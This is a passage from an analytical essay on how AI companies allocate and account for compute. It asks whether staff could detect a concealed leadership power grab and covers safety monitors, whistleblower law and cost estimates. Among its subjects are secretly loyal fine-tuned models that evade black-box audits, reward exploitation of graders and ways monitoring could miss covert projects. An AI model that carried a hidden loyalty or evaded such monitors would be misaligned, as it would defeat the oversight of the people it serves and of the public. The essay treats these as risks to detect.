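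GPU-hours also measure how long a job occupies a chip, not how many calculations the chip performs. Epoch AI notes that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final training runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug their code and lose time to failed jobs. So a team that mostly runs experiments may perform fewer calculations than a training team with the same number of GPU-hours.

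### Work with two purposes

Even after a company settles on a total and a conversion, it still has to decide what counts as safety. OpenAI's new monitoring system illustrates the difficulty. After the Hugging Face incident, the company expanded its automated checks on its own models during training and testing. According to OpenAI, classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. If a classifier finds a possible problem, it passes the case to more powerful AI investigators, which look for data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real violation within 30 minutes.

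OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of "the inference compute being monitored", and says the share varies considerably between workloads. This figure is unrelated to the 20 percent that the company promised for superalignment in 2023. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, correctly explained that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* first made the same comparison, but then wrongly described the monitoring as using a fifth of a computing cluster.

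Monitoring at this rate can use at most a sixth of a cluster, not a fifth. Even if the cluster ran only monitored inference, every 100 GPU-hours of inference would require another 20 for the monitors, so the monitors would use 20 of every 120 GPU-hours. Across a whole fleet, the share would normally be much smaller. If 90,000 of the example company's 300,000 H100-equivalents in research ran models that need monitoring, the monitors would use 18,000, which is 6 percent of research compute and 2 percent of the fleet.

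It is debatable whether those 18,000 belong under safety. The monitors exist to catch dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI treats them as one of its three main safeguards. But they produce no new knowledge about how to control AI, and the company needs them to continue training more capable models, so an accountant could reasonably count them as a cost of that training. OpenAI's alignment work during training is even harder to classify. The company is teaching its most capable models to be more honest about their limitations and to stop exploiting flaws in how it grades them. Both changes could make the models safer and would make them more useful to customers.

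Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a rule for such cases. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies spend on making models more capable, which requires defining the activities that count. The definition has to cover enough activities that restricting them slows progress even if companies relabel their work to avoid the limit. It also has to be simple enough for reasonable experts to agree on most cases.

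They observe that the simplest definition that meets these conditions would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They propose a narrower one because companies could use the compute outside the limit to improve safety, and because letting outsiders use the models spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their definition leaves out "narrow safety activities" and narrow product development, but they would consider dropping either exception if it made the rule too hard to apply. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss work that speeds up progress. They also consider activities that use very little compute too small to matter.

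Dean and Larsen similarly count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if the work also improves safety. If half of the safety research in the example improves capabilities, both definitions would probably exclude that half from the safety total. The table shows how much the choice of category changes the result when every figure is already in H100-equivalents.

| What the company counts as safety | H100-equivalents | Share of fleet | Share of research compute |
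|---|---|---|---|
| Only safety research that does not improve capabilities | 18,000 | 2% | 6% |
| All safety research | 36,000 | 4% | 12% |
| All safety research and the monitoring of its own models | 54,000 | 6% | 18% |

The company could thus report anything from 2 to 18 percent without reallocating any compute. To check whether leaders have kept a promise, an employee needs to apply the definition the leaders used when they made it. If they never gave one, a low figure under Westover and Sheffield's rule does not show that they fell short, because the rule is designed to count doubtful work in the other category.

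Counting every doubtful case as capability research makes sense for a limit on AI progress, because a company then gains little by disguising such research. It helps much less with finding an unexplained use of compute, because a secret training run recorded as capability research would be mixed in with even more legitimate jobs. An employee would need the individual log entries to find it.

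## How much can staff see, and what may they say about it?

Most people at an AI company see only a small part of its compute allocation, and the few who see most of it often don't know what each job is for. An employee who notices a divergence then has to work out whom they may lawfully tell. California protects some reports to managers and officials, but a report of a compute figure alone would rarely qualify.

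### The view from each job

To find a divergence, an employee needs to know how much compute each team may use, which jobs are running, how much the company spends in total and what each job is for. Companies seldom disclose who can see each of these, so the table combines a few documented facts with inferences from what each role normally involves. D marks an entry documented for at least one company, and I marks an inference.

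| Role | Compute limits | Jobs | Total spending | Purpose of a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Own team's (D) | Own, perhaps others' (I) | No (I) | Own projects (D) |
| Team lead | Own team's, and refused requests (D) | Own team's (I) | No (I) | Own team's projects (I) |
| Cluster engineer | Most teams' (I) | Most (D) | Number of machines (I) | Labels and code at best (I) |
| Finance | Budgets in money (I) | No (I) | Yes (I) | Rarely (I) |
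| Security | No (I) | Those that raise alerts (D) | No (I) | Sometimes (I) |
| Executive | Yes, and extra grants (D) | On request (I) | Yes (I) | Projects they know of (I) |
| Board member | On request (I) | No (I) | Yes (I) | What executives report (I) |
| Cloud provider | No (I) | Whether its machines are busy (I) | Its own bills (I) | No (I) |

Researchers know best which of their own compute requests were refused. Kahn's sources on the superalignment team, for example, knew the team's budget and that managers had refused its requests. Researchers learn about other teams' compute mostly by waiting in the same queue and talking to colleagues. Team leads probably learn somewhat more, because they have to argue against each other for their budgets.

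Cluster engineers can probably see the most about the jobs themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster, and Claude worked through the running jobs until it found the debugging setting that caused the crashes. An engineer with that much access can presumably see who owns a job, how many chips it uses and how long it has run, but may not know its purpose, because repairing a job doesn't require it.

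Finance staff see the bills. They probably couldn't tell one training run from another, but they might be the only people outside the leadership to notice a contract for machines that the company's engineers never use. Security staff look for theft and for models that misbehave. OpenAI's monitoring system pages staff about its most serious alerts, but a concealed project whose models behaved as intended might never trigger one.

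Executives can see the most because they make the decisions. At OpenAI, they ruled on individual requests for extra chips. Even so, a chief executive can't know the purpose of every job. Dean and Larsen list risks that would remain under their disclosure proposal, including deception by executives and internal conspiracies that the leadership doesn't know about. An outside director who wanted to check the allocation would normally have to get the figures from the executives who decided it.

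A cloud provider knows how many machines it has rented to a developer and can probably measure how much power they draw, but it would normally have no right to read the developer's code. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent from several providers, so each provider sees only some of the machines each company uses.

These partial views are more useful in combination. If finance staff knew that the company was paying for a million chips and cluster engineers could account for 970,000, the two groups would have to compare numbers to discover that 30,000 were missing. They would ordinarily have no reason to do so.

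### Code names and closed projects

Even an engineer who could list every job might not learn what many of them were for, because companies sometimes hide a project's purpose from their own staff. OpenAI has used a system called "information tenting", in which only people formally admitted to a project may work on or discuss it. According to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*, this separates even senior staff from one another. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched*, reports that OpenAI applied the policy to o1, a model then code-named Strawberry. McKay, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, mentions fingerprint scanners at the doors, computers that never connect to the internet and limits on discussing projects in shared spaces.

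Much of this coverage relays a single *Financial Times* report of July 2025, which relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE (2025) notes, so the articles don't independently confirm each other. The coverage also concerns only OpenAI, although any developer with valuable secrets has similar reasons to restrict access to them.

To most of OpenAI's staff, o1 could have looked like an unexplained use of compute. A cluster engineer outside the project might have seen a large block of chips assigned to a project called Strawberry and found nobody who was allowed to explain it. The project turned out to be a commercial product, so an employee who treated every closed project as a sign of a plot would have been wrong about this one.

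Broad labels hide a job's purpose even when nobody intends them to. A company might use the label "post-training" for all work that shapes a model's behaviour after its main training. The label would fit both a run that makes the model more polite and one that makes it secretly loyal to the chief executive.

Isolated machines could hide even more. City AM reports that OpenAI develops sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments. If these projects run on machines outside the shared cluster, their jobs might not appear in the queue most engineers see. But the report doesn't give the size of these environments, and an offline computer that stores secret code is much easier to set aside than thousands of chips, which need power, cooling and maintenance staff.

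OpenAI says the secrecy is meant to prevent theft, and McKay writes that the company believes Chinese rivals are systematically stealing its advances. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI tightened security faster after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Tenting would do little against that method, known as distillation, because anyone who can use a model can collect its answers, but it would help more against spies and hackers. In 2023, a hacker broke into an OpenAI employee forum and obtained internal secrets, according to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*. An intruder on a forum can read only what employees write there, so OpenAI has a good reason to limit what employees know and discuss.

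That makes tenting very weak evidence of bad intent. It also means that leaders with something to hide would not need an excuse for secrecy, because their staff would already be used to closed projects and know not to ask about them. City AM reports that the system has frustrated some teams and slowed their work together, but complaints about inconvenience would not necessarily help anyone learn what a project is for.

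### When agents do the work

AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, reduce the number of people who need to know about a project. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents at Anthropic overtook employees in total hours worked in March 2026, and by August were working six hours for every human hour. If 3,500 employees, roughly the number Anthropic had in October, each work 40 hours a week, that ratio implies about 840,000 agent hours a week, or 5,000 agents running around the clock. The actual number may well be higher, because the company study behind the figures, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), gives the ratio for interactive agents, which presumably leaves out those that run unattended.

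*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that agents also pass work to other agents, sometimes dozens of separate tasks. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, coordinating through a shared database. Five people signed the account, and others may have helped, but if the agents had been human workers, 1,000 people could have mentioned the project to a friend in another department.

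Employees also learn about each other's work by chance less often. One told Anthropic that small favours between colleagues, such as helping to get a script running, used to create "a little mutual awareness". Claude now gives that help faster, but a researcher who asks Claude doesn't tell a colleague what the script is for.

Employees also have little attention to spare. Wilmers and colleagues found that even nontechnical employees would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produce, so they are unlikely to follow what other people's agents are doing.

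On the other hand, agents' work usually leaves records that people can search. People can plan something in secret by talking in a corridor, but an agent that starts a training run normally has to send a request, use code and occupy chips, and the company's systems can log each step. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Anthropic's study described private work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged" in a workplace that relies heavily on AI. The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents also rose from 10 to 22 percent, and this work includes building tools that show what the agents are doing.

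An employee with access to the logs could ask an agent to list every job whose owner, code and data match no known project. In Anthropic's account of the crashing jobs, Claude took about two hours to do work that normally takes two to three days. A search for unexplained jobs might be similarly quick, since it also involves checking many jobs to find the few that don't fit.

The search would fail if the employee lacked permission to see the relevant jobs or if the log omitted some machines. It would also leave a record that the people behind a concealed project might be able to read. Automation therefore makes staff less likely to notice a strange project by accident, but it makes finding one deliberately easier for somebody with full access, which most staff don't have.

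### Contracts that discourage talking

Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements gave staff a strong financial reason to keep quiet after leaving. Departing employees had to sign a strict promise not to disparage the company. According to Kahn, OpenAI could take back their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they criticised it publicly or even acknowledged that the promise existed. The company told employees they would also lose the equity if they refused to sign.

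Vox reported these terms in May 2024. Altman responded that he had been unaware of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and was correcting its paperwork, and he invited former employees to contact him about agreements they had signed.

A threat like this can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out. A former researcher who announced that the superalignment team had received 2 percent of OpenAI's compute could have broken a promise not to criticise the company, even if the claim was true. Even without such a promise, an employee who publishes an internal allocation may break an ordinary confidentiality agreement, because AI companies generally treat these figures as confidential.

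### Who SB 53 protects

California limited such contracts in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. The act applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers or violations, or retaliate against one who does. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

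Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear whether this definition includes only part of the safety team or everyone with some responsibility for information security. The broad reading would cover security staff and possibly many cluster engineers. Finance staff probably aren't covered, although they may be the ones who see a suspicious contract. The law doesn't protect contractors or board members.

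The danger a covered employee reports must be a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a "catastrophic risk". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property damage, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.2*.

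The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by escaping the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.

The law protects more employees when they report a violation than when they report a danger. LawAI explains that any employee, covered or not, may report a suspected breach of SB 53 to the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. Breaches include failing to follow the company's published safety framework and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it.

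### Would a divergence qualify?

An employee could report a shortfall under SB 53 if the company had put its figure in its published framework. Suppose a large developer's framework promised 8 percent of its fleet to safety research, and an employee had records showing 3 percent. The employee would have reasonable cause to think that the company was not following its framework, and would not have to prove that anyone was in danger. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish their compute disclosures as part of this framework. Employees could then lawfully report a false figure to the authorities.

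The case would be much weaker if the company had given the 8 percent figure only at a staff meeting. A broken promise was not necessarily false when made. The company might also answer that it had counted monitoring as safety research. OpenAI made its superalignment pledge more than two years before SB 53 became law, so an employee who wanted to report that shortfall under SB 53 would probably need a newer statement in which OpenAI repeated the promise or claimed to have kept it.

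An unexplained use of compute would hardly ever qualify by itself. An employee who sees 30,000 chips assigned to an unfamiliar code name has found something odd, but can't name a specific danger or a law that anyone has broken. The employee would need to know more about the work, such as that its training data included detailed instructions for making a pathogen.

SB 53 might not cover even solid evidence of a covert power grab. LawAI points out that the law does not cover the risk of a model committing a cyberattack, murder or theft at a human's direction, whatever the scale. In a covert power grab, the AI would mostly be following instructions from the company's leaders. A lawyer could argue that a model secretly loyal to the chief executive has escaped its developer's control, since the developer is the company and not one person, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree. Even if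 it did, a seizure of power that killed few people and destroyed little property would fall below the law's threshold.

California's general whistleblower law might protect such an employee better. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers reports of suspected violations of laws that protect shareholders, investors, employees and the public, according to CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*. An executive who secretly used the company's chips for a personal project might be defrauding its shareholders, and a company that misled investors about its compute might be breaking securities law. A discrepancy in the usage records probably wouldn't establish reasonable cause on its own, but the case would be much stronger if the employee also had an invoice that someone had hidden from the board.

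Neither law explicitly protects an employee who gives a figure to a journalist or posts it online, even when the danger is imminent. So even if SB 53 had existed at the time, it would not have clearly protected the people who told Kahn about the superalignment team's compute.

Employees who have only a suspicion can raise it inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) describes the anonymous reporting process that SB 53 requires. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter. This could alert the board to an unexplained use of compute.

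Asking about unexplained chips could alert the person responsible. SB 53 keeps a report from any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it, but an employee who only asks a question has accused nobody. The company may also be able to work out who sent an anonymous report, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying. If the report contains details of a project that only 20 people know about, there are few possible senders. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, but an employee who suffers retaliation can also sue for damages.

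Employees whose contracts fall under another state's law cannot rely on these protections. In January 2026, CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described proposals for a federal equivalent as stalled. According to LawAI, New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in one way. It protects reports of significant harm to even one person, so an employee there would not have to show that more than 50 people were at risk.

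## How much compute would a concealed project need?

A concealed project could need anything from a few hundred GPU-hours to several billion dollars' worth of compute. Changing how an existing model behaves takes the least. Giving an existing model substantial further training takes more, and running many copies of a model for private ends can take more still. Training a separate frontier model, one about as capable as the best any company has, takes the most. An employee watching the company's compute totals would have a good chance of noticing a separate frontier model but would almost certainly miss a small change to an existing one.

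Outsiders can estimate these sizes only very roughly, because the leading AI companies seldom publish compute figures for their models. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) urges them to publish how much compute they used to train each model, a figure they already have. Until they do, estimates must rely on total spending, the number of chips the companies have, and assumptions about the models.

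### A project's share of the fleet

The larger the part of the fleet that a project occupies, the easier it is to notice in the totals:

visible share = compute the project uses ÷ compute the whole fleet provides in the same period

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026. A project that used one percent of that would cost about $400 million, which would have been more than nine tenths of Anthropic's compute budget in 2023. In late 2026, idle machines alone might account for several percent of the total. The project would also be well within the error of about 6 percent that Dean and Larsen think would remain even after much stricter auditing.

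Some projects are easier to measure in chips than in dollars, so comparing them requires a price per GPU-hour. Published figures for OpenAI suggest about $2 per H100-equivalent hour. According to Epoch AI, the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend in 2026 was triple its 2025 total, so it spent about $17 billion in 2025. If its fleet grew steadily that year to 1.7 million H100-equivalents, it averaged about 900,000 and provided about 8 billion GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, $400 million pays for 200 million GPU-hours, or about 23,000 H100s running all year.

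A project's share of compute also depends on the period measured. If a project used $100 million of Anthropic's compute in a single month, it would take 3 percent of that month's total, 1 percent of the quarter's and 0.25 percent of the year's. An engineer who sees daily usage therefore has a better chance of noticing a short project than a director who gets an annual summary.

Outsiders may not know how much compute a company has. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. A project using 10,000 of them would use 1 percent of the total at the low end of that range and 0.4 percent at the high end.

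### Changing an existing model

Researchers have already given small models a secret loyalty. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* describes experiments that fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available model. Fine-tuning gives a finished model a relatively small amount of extra training. In narrow circumstances, the altered models encouraged users to take extremely harmful actions that favoured a particular politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

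The largest of the three had 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. If the fine-tuning used 100 million tokens, a generous amount for a light change, it would take about 2 × 10^19 operations. Forethought assumes that an H100 has a peak speed of 2 × 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 percent of that in practice. One H100 would then finish in about seven hours. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 200 GPU-hours, which cost about $400.

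A real project would probably involve failed attempts and a lot of testing. If these raised the total a thousandfold, it would come to 200,000 GPU-hours, or $400,000, which is 0.001 percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending. If all of it ran on one day, it would use less than half a percent of that day's compute. Even if this estimate were ten times too low, the project would not be visible in the company's totals.

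The Qwen experiments may be a poor guide to how much compute a more dangerous loyalty would need, though. Forethought reserves the term "secret loyalty" for models that reliably and flexibly pursue someone's interests, as distinct from models that misbehave only on a few rare inputs. Building such a loyal model without anyone noticing might take a long research effort, which could use far more compute than the final change to the model.

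Further training might aim to give the model new skills or to change its behaviour much more thoroughly. If it used 1 to 10 percent of the compute in a $1 billion training run, it would cost $10 million to $100 million. At Anthropic, this would be 0.025 to 0.25 percent of a year's compute. If it used nearly as much compute as the original run, it would cost about as much as training a separate frontier model.

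Specialists in arms control think outside inspection becomes worthwhile at around this size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) examines how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules. It limits its proposals to the use of thousands of AI chips for multiple months, so that inspectors would not intrude on smaller activities. At the low end, 2,000 H100s running for two months would provide about 3 million GPU-hours and cost $6 million. Ten thousand running for six months would provide 44 million GPU-hours and cost about $88 million.

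So such an inspection scheme might detect substantial further training, but a light change to a model would use far too little compute to be detected. The inspectors would also have much better evidence than most employees do. Baker and colleagues propose security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between them, power sensors and interviews with staff. An employee who saw only the company's compute totals would be looking for a difference of a fraction of a percent.

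### Running many copies

Leaders could also run many copies of the unmodified model for their own purposes, such as political strategy or weapons research. One percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 17,000 H100-equivalents. The number of copies these chips could run depends on the model's size and how fast each copy works.

Suppose that a copy is one session continuously producing 100 tokens a second, close to the 117 that Forethought cites for OpenAI's GPT-4o in January 2025, and that the model uses 200 billion parameters for each token. Producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so each copy needs 4 × 10^13 operations a second. Chips are often less efficient at producing text than at training, so assume that an H100 achieves 2 × 10^14 operations a second, only 10 percent of its theoretical speed. Each chip can then run five copies, and 1 percent of the fleet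 can run 85,000.

The most uncertain assumption is the model's size, which the leading companies generally keep secret. The same chips would run about 17,000 copies of a model that used a trillion parameters for each token, or 340,000 copies of one that used 50 billion. Agents that read long documents would need more compute, while agents that spend much of their time waiting for other programs would need less. A reasonable estimate is therefore between ten thousand and a few hundred thousand copies.

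Forethought also makes an estimate based on the human brain. It cites an estimate that a brain performs the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second, and supposes that AI will eventually match human experts with the same amount of computation. On that basis, the 17,000 chips could run from about 140 to 1.4 million copies of such an AI. This range is too wide to be very useful for planning, but it includes the estimate for a current model.

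Each copy can also work all 8,760 hours of the year, while Forethought puts the average American working year at about 1,800 hours. Running nonstop, the 85,000 copies would work as many hours as about 410,000 full-time employees. An hour of a copy's work may be worth much less than an hour of an expert's, or much more, depending on the task.

Many private uses would need far less than 1 percent of the fleet. Under the same assumptions, the team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would occupy about 200 chips, or roughly 0.01 percent of OpenAI's fleet. A chief executive who wanted confidential political advice might need even fewer chips.

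Even a very large research programme might take only 0.5 percent of the company's chips. Forethought cites an estimate that about 20 million full-time equivalents work in research and development worldwide. Matching the working hours of 1 percent of them would take about 41,000 AI copies, running on roughly 8,200 chips. If the copies were as good as human researchers, the company's leaders would have the equivalent of a private research organisation of 200,000 people.

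The leaders might prefer to use the same compute to run fewer copies, with more compute for each problem. Forethought gives the example of OpenAI's o1, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from around 20 percent to around 80 percent when it was given more compute. An employee looking at totals would see the same 8,200 chips in use whether they were running 41,000 quick copies or a few thousand slower, more capable ones.

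Ordinary use of AI inside companies is also growing so fast that a concealed project could soon account for only a small part of it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If a concealed project equalled 10 percent of that use and stayed the same size, its share would fall to about 0.16 percent after six more months of doubling.

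Scarcity makes diverted compute harder to hide. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for the text AI models produce appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply it. A manager who is turning customers away is much more likely to notice the loss of 17,000 chips than of 200.

### Training a separate frontier model

A separate frontier model would be much harder to overlook. Forethought cites a 2024 estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. A $1 billion run would take 2.5 percent of Anthropic's annual compute spending. If it lasted three months, it would take 10 percent of that quarter's spending and occupy about 230,000 H100-equivalents throughout. Other teams would probably notice that so many chips were unavailable, and the engineers who kept the chips running would know about the job.

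That cost covers only the training run. Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a project that had to repeat all the other research might need ten times the compute of its final run. That would cost $10 billion, a quarter of Anthropic's annual spending. Leaders working inside an established company could use its existing methods and data, so their costs would probably be closer to the cost of the training run alone.

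If AI takes over the research, a small group will no longer need hundreds of researchers who might talk about the project, but it will still need the chips. Compute use could then become one of the few remaining signs that staff can see.

The table compares the four kinds of project at $2 per GPU-hour. The ranges come from the assumptions above and show only orders of magnitude.

| Project | Cost of compute | Share of $40 billion a year |
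|---|---|---|
| Light change to an existing model, including up to 1,000 attempts | $400 to $400,000 | 0.000001% to 0.001% |
| Further training of an existing model | $10 million to $100 million | 0.025% to 0.25% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 copies running for a year | $4 million to $350 million | 0.01% to 0.9% |
| Separate frontier model | $1 billion to $10 billion | 2.5% to 25% |

A compute divergence is strong evidence of a concealed project only when the project is very large. If a company's records account for all but 0.5 percent of its fleet, staff can be fairly confident that nobody is using the missing compute to train a separate frontier model, but they can't rule out a private workforce of tens of thousands of agents. Compute totals are close to useless for detecting a secret loyalty that takes only light training to instill.

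Leaders who wanted to seize power might have little reason to train a separate frontier model, because they would already control the company's best one. None of Forethought's three risk factors requires a second model of the same quality. A separate model would make more sense if the leaders couldn't alter the main one without colleagues noticing, or if they wanted a model well ahead of the one everyone else in the company was using.

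### How growth makes a project harder to see

If Anthropic's compute spending keeps growing fourfold a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports, a project that keeps costing $400 million a year will fall from 1 percent of the total to 0.25 percent after one year. At OpenAI's threefold growth, a project that started at 1 percent would fall to 0.33 percent if its cost stayed constant. The share of such a project after *t* years is its starting share divided by *g* to the power *t*, where *g* is the factor by which the company's total compute spending grows each year.

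The cost of a project can also change. According to a footnote in Forethought's report, each year the cost of developing a frontier model rises 2.5-fold and the compute needed to reach any given level of performance falls threefold. The table applies these trends to Anthropic's spending, assuming that the price of compute stays the same and that a frontier model initially costs $1 billion to train.

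| | Late 2026 | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annual compute spending | $40 billion | $160 billion | $640 billion |
| Project with a fixed cost of $400 million a year | 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% |
| New model at the frontier of its time | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| New model only as good as the best of late 2026 | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.02% |

Training a model at the frontier of its time remains fairly visible because the compute it needs grows almost as fast as the fleet. Matching the best models of late 2026 becomes harder to see, because each year it takes a third as much compute while the fleet grows fourfold, so its share of the fleet falls by a factor of twelve. Such an older model might be of little use to leaders against rivals and authorities with newer ones, but it would still be dangerous if it was good enough at hacking or weapons design.

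Growth may well slow before the second year is over. The $640 billion in the table is not far below the $750 billion listed in Anthropic's draft prospectus for several years of future computing bills. Even if growth were only twofold a year, the $400 million project's share would be 0.25 percent after two years.

Leaders might also expand a project along with the fleet, which would keep its share of compute the same but let it accomplish much more. Forethought uses an estimate that the largest AI company will have compute equal to about 100 million H100s by 2030. One percent of that would be a million H100-equivalents, almost 60 times as many as 1 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. At five copies per chip, those chips could run five million copies of a model. A 1 percent threshold that seems strict in 2026 could therefore be far too loose by 2030.

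### Making a loyal model and using it

A small change to a model may still lead to a project that needs a lot of compute. The most ambitious routes to power that Forethought describes depend on very large AI workforces. In one, AI systems rapidly develop autonomous weapons without human workers who might report the plan. In another, they hack into the robots and weapons that the state's military already uses. Forethought describes a leading company running millions of superintelligent systems at once. By contrast, it doesn't suggest that leaders would need an unusual share of the company's chips to insert a secret loyalty.

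In his AXRP interview, Davidson said that a company could still have much work to do after making its main model secretly loyal. He doesn't expect a general model to control every drone and robot directly, so the company's AI would have to help design new weapons and the specialised systems that run them, perhaps hundreds of systems in all. It would also have to ensure that the same small group could ultimately control all of them, while military contractors reviewed the designs. Davidson called this a significant technical hurdle that might be impossible to overcome.

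*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the LessWrong forum, likewise argues that a secret loyalty can cause catastrophic harm only if the model is capable enough and deployed in the right places. Neither source gives a compute figure for this later stage. But using tens of thousands of agents to design weapons would take far more compute than the few hundred GPU-hours of a light fine-tuning run, so staff who missed the fine-tuning might still notice the later work.

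They might also notice the research that came before it. According to the LessWrong post, an individual researcher probably could not create a dangerous secret loyalty without substantial help from AI. Davidson imagined a million very capable AI systems working out how to make a model pass every test. At five copies per chip, they would need 200,000 H100-equivalents, or about 12 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. He was illustrating how much a large research effort could achieve, not estimating what the job would take. But if a convincing loyalty required research on anything like that scale, creating it would be as conspicuous as training a frontier model.

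However, the later use of a loyal model may not appear as unexplained compute. If a government bought the model and used it for ordinary work, the company would correctly record that compute as serving a customer. A loyal model needs about as much compute to answer an official's question as a model without the loyalty. According to the LessWrong post, such a model would probably behave well for a long time before acting. During that time, the company's compute records could look normal while the model gained influence.

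Large later use would therefore help staff spot the project mainly if leaders ran the model on the company's own fleet for purposes they couldn't explain. Even then the warning might come late, because the loyal model would already exist and might be helping to build its successors. To catch a secret loyalty earlier, Forethought recommends examining the models, their training data and the code used to train them. The LessWrong post suggests monitoring the messages people send to automated AI researchers, since someone would have to ask for the loyalty in fairly plain language, though that request might be only a few sentences long and use almost no compute.

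## How can a sinister divergence be told from an ordinary one?

An employee who finds a divergence knows where some compute went or didn't go, but not why. Most divergences probably have ordinary causes. Companies misjudge demand, wait for data centres to open, change their research plans and keep secrets from competitors, and any of these can produce the same figures as a covert power grab. A sign is therefore useful only if it appears much more often when leaders are hiding a power grab than when they aren't.

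### Customers, buildings and growth

Customer demand can pull compute away from research at short notice. In April, Tech Brew (2026) reported that OpenAI had scrapped its video model, Sora, partly to free up compute. Anthropic had begun metering customers' use on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, and Google had limited free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and would still fall short of full demand. A safety team that lost chips in those months may just have lost them to paying customers. Staff who were never told where Sora's chips went might also have noticed unexplained new work elsewhere in the fleet.

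Better planning would not prevent all of this. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told an interviewer that tiny changes in weekly or monthly growth compound into very different outcomes, making the range extremely wide one to two years ahead (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Over two years, demand increases about fifteenfold if it grows 12 percent a month and almost twenty-nine-fold if it grows 15 percent. A company that bought chips for the lower rate but experienced the higher one would have about half the compute it needed, and would have to cut some team's planned allocation.

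Compute can also arrive late. Most of Anthropic's comes from multi-year commitments made well before the machines are usable, according to the company's registration statement, which Gan cites. Staff may therefore hear about capacity long before they can use it. Suppose a company promises safety research 72,000 chips, or 8 percent of a fleet of 900,000, and half of the 72,000 will be in a data centre due to open in March. If the data centre opens in June, safety research will have about 4 percent for three months, although nobody has decided to give it less.

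Growth can cause a shortfall even when everything arrives on time, because a team that keeps the same number of chips has a shrinking share of the fleet. At Anthropic's recent pace of growth, a safety team would have to find good uses for four times as much compute within a year to keep its share, which is difficult for a group that hires slowly.

### Why the best split keeps moving

Even a company with perfect forecasts would have reason to revise its allocation often. The economic argument comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, a response to an outside assessment that credited AI itself with 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and research compute runs the tests. More of either is of little use without the other. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt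 in which

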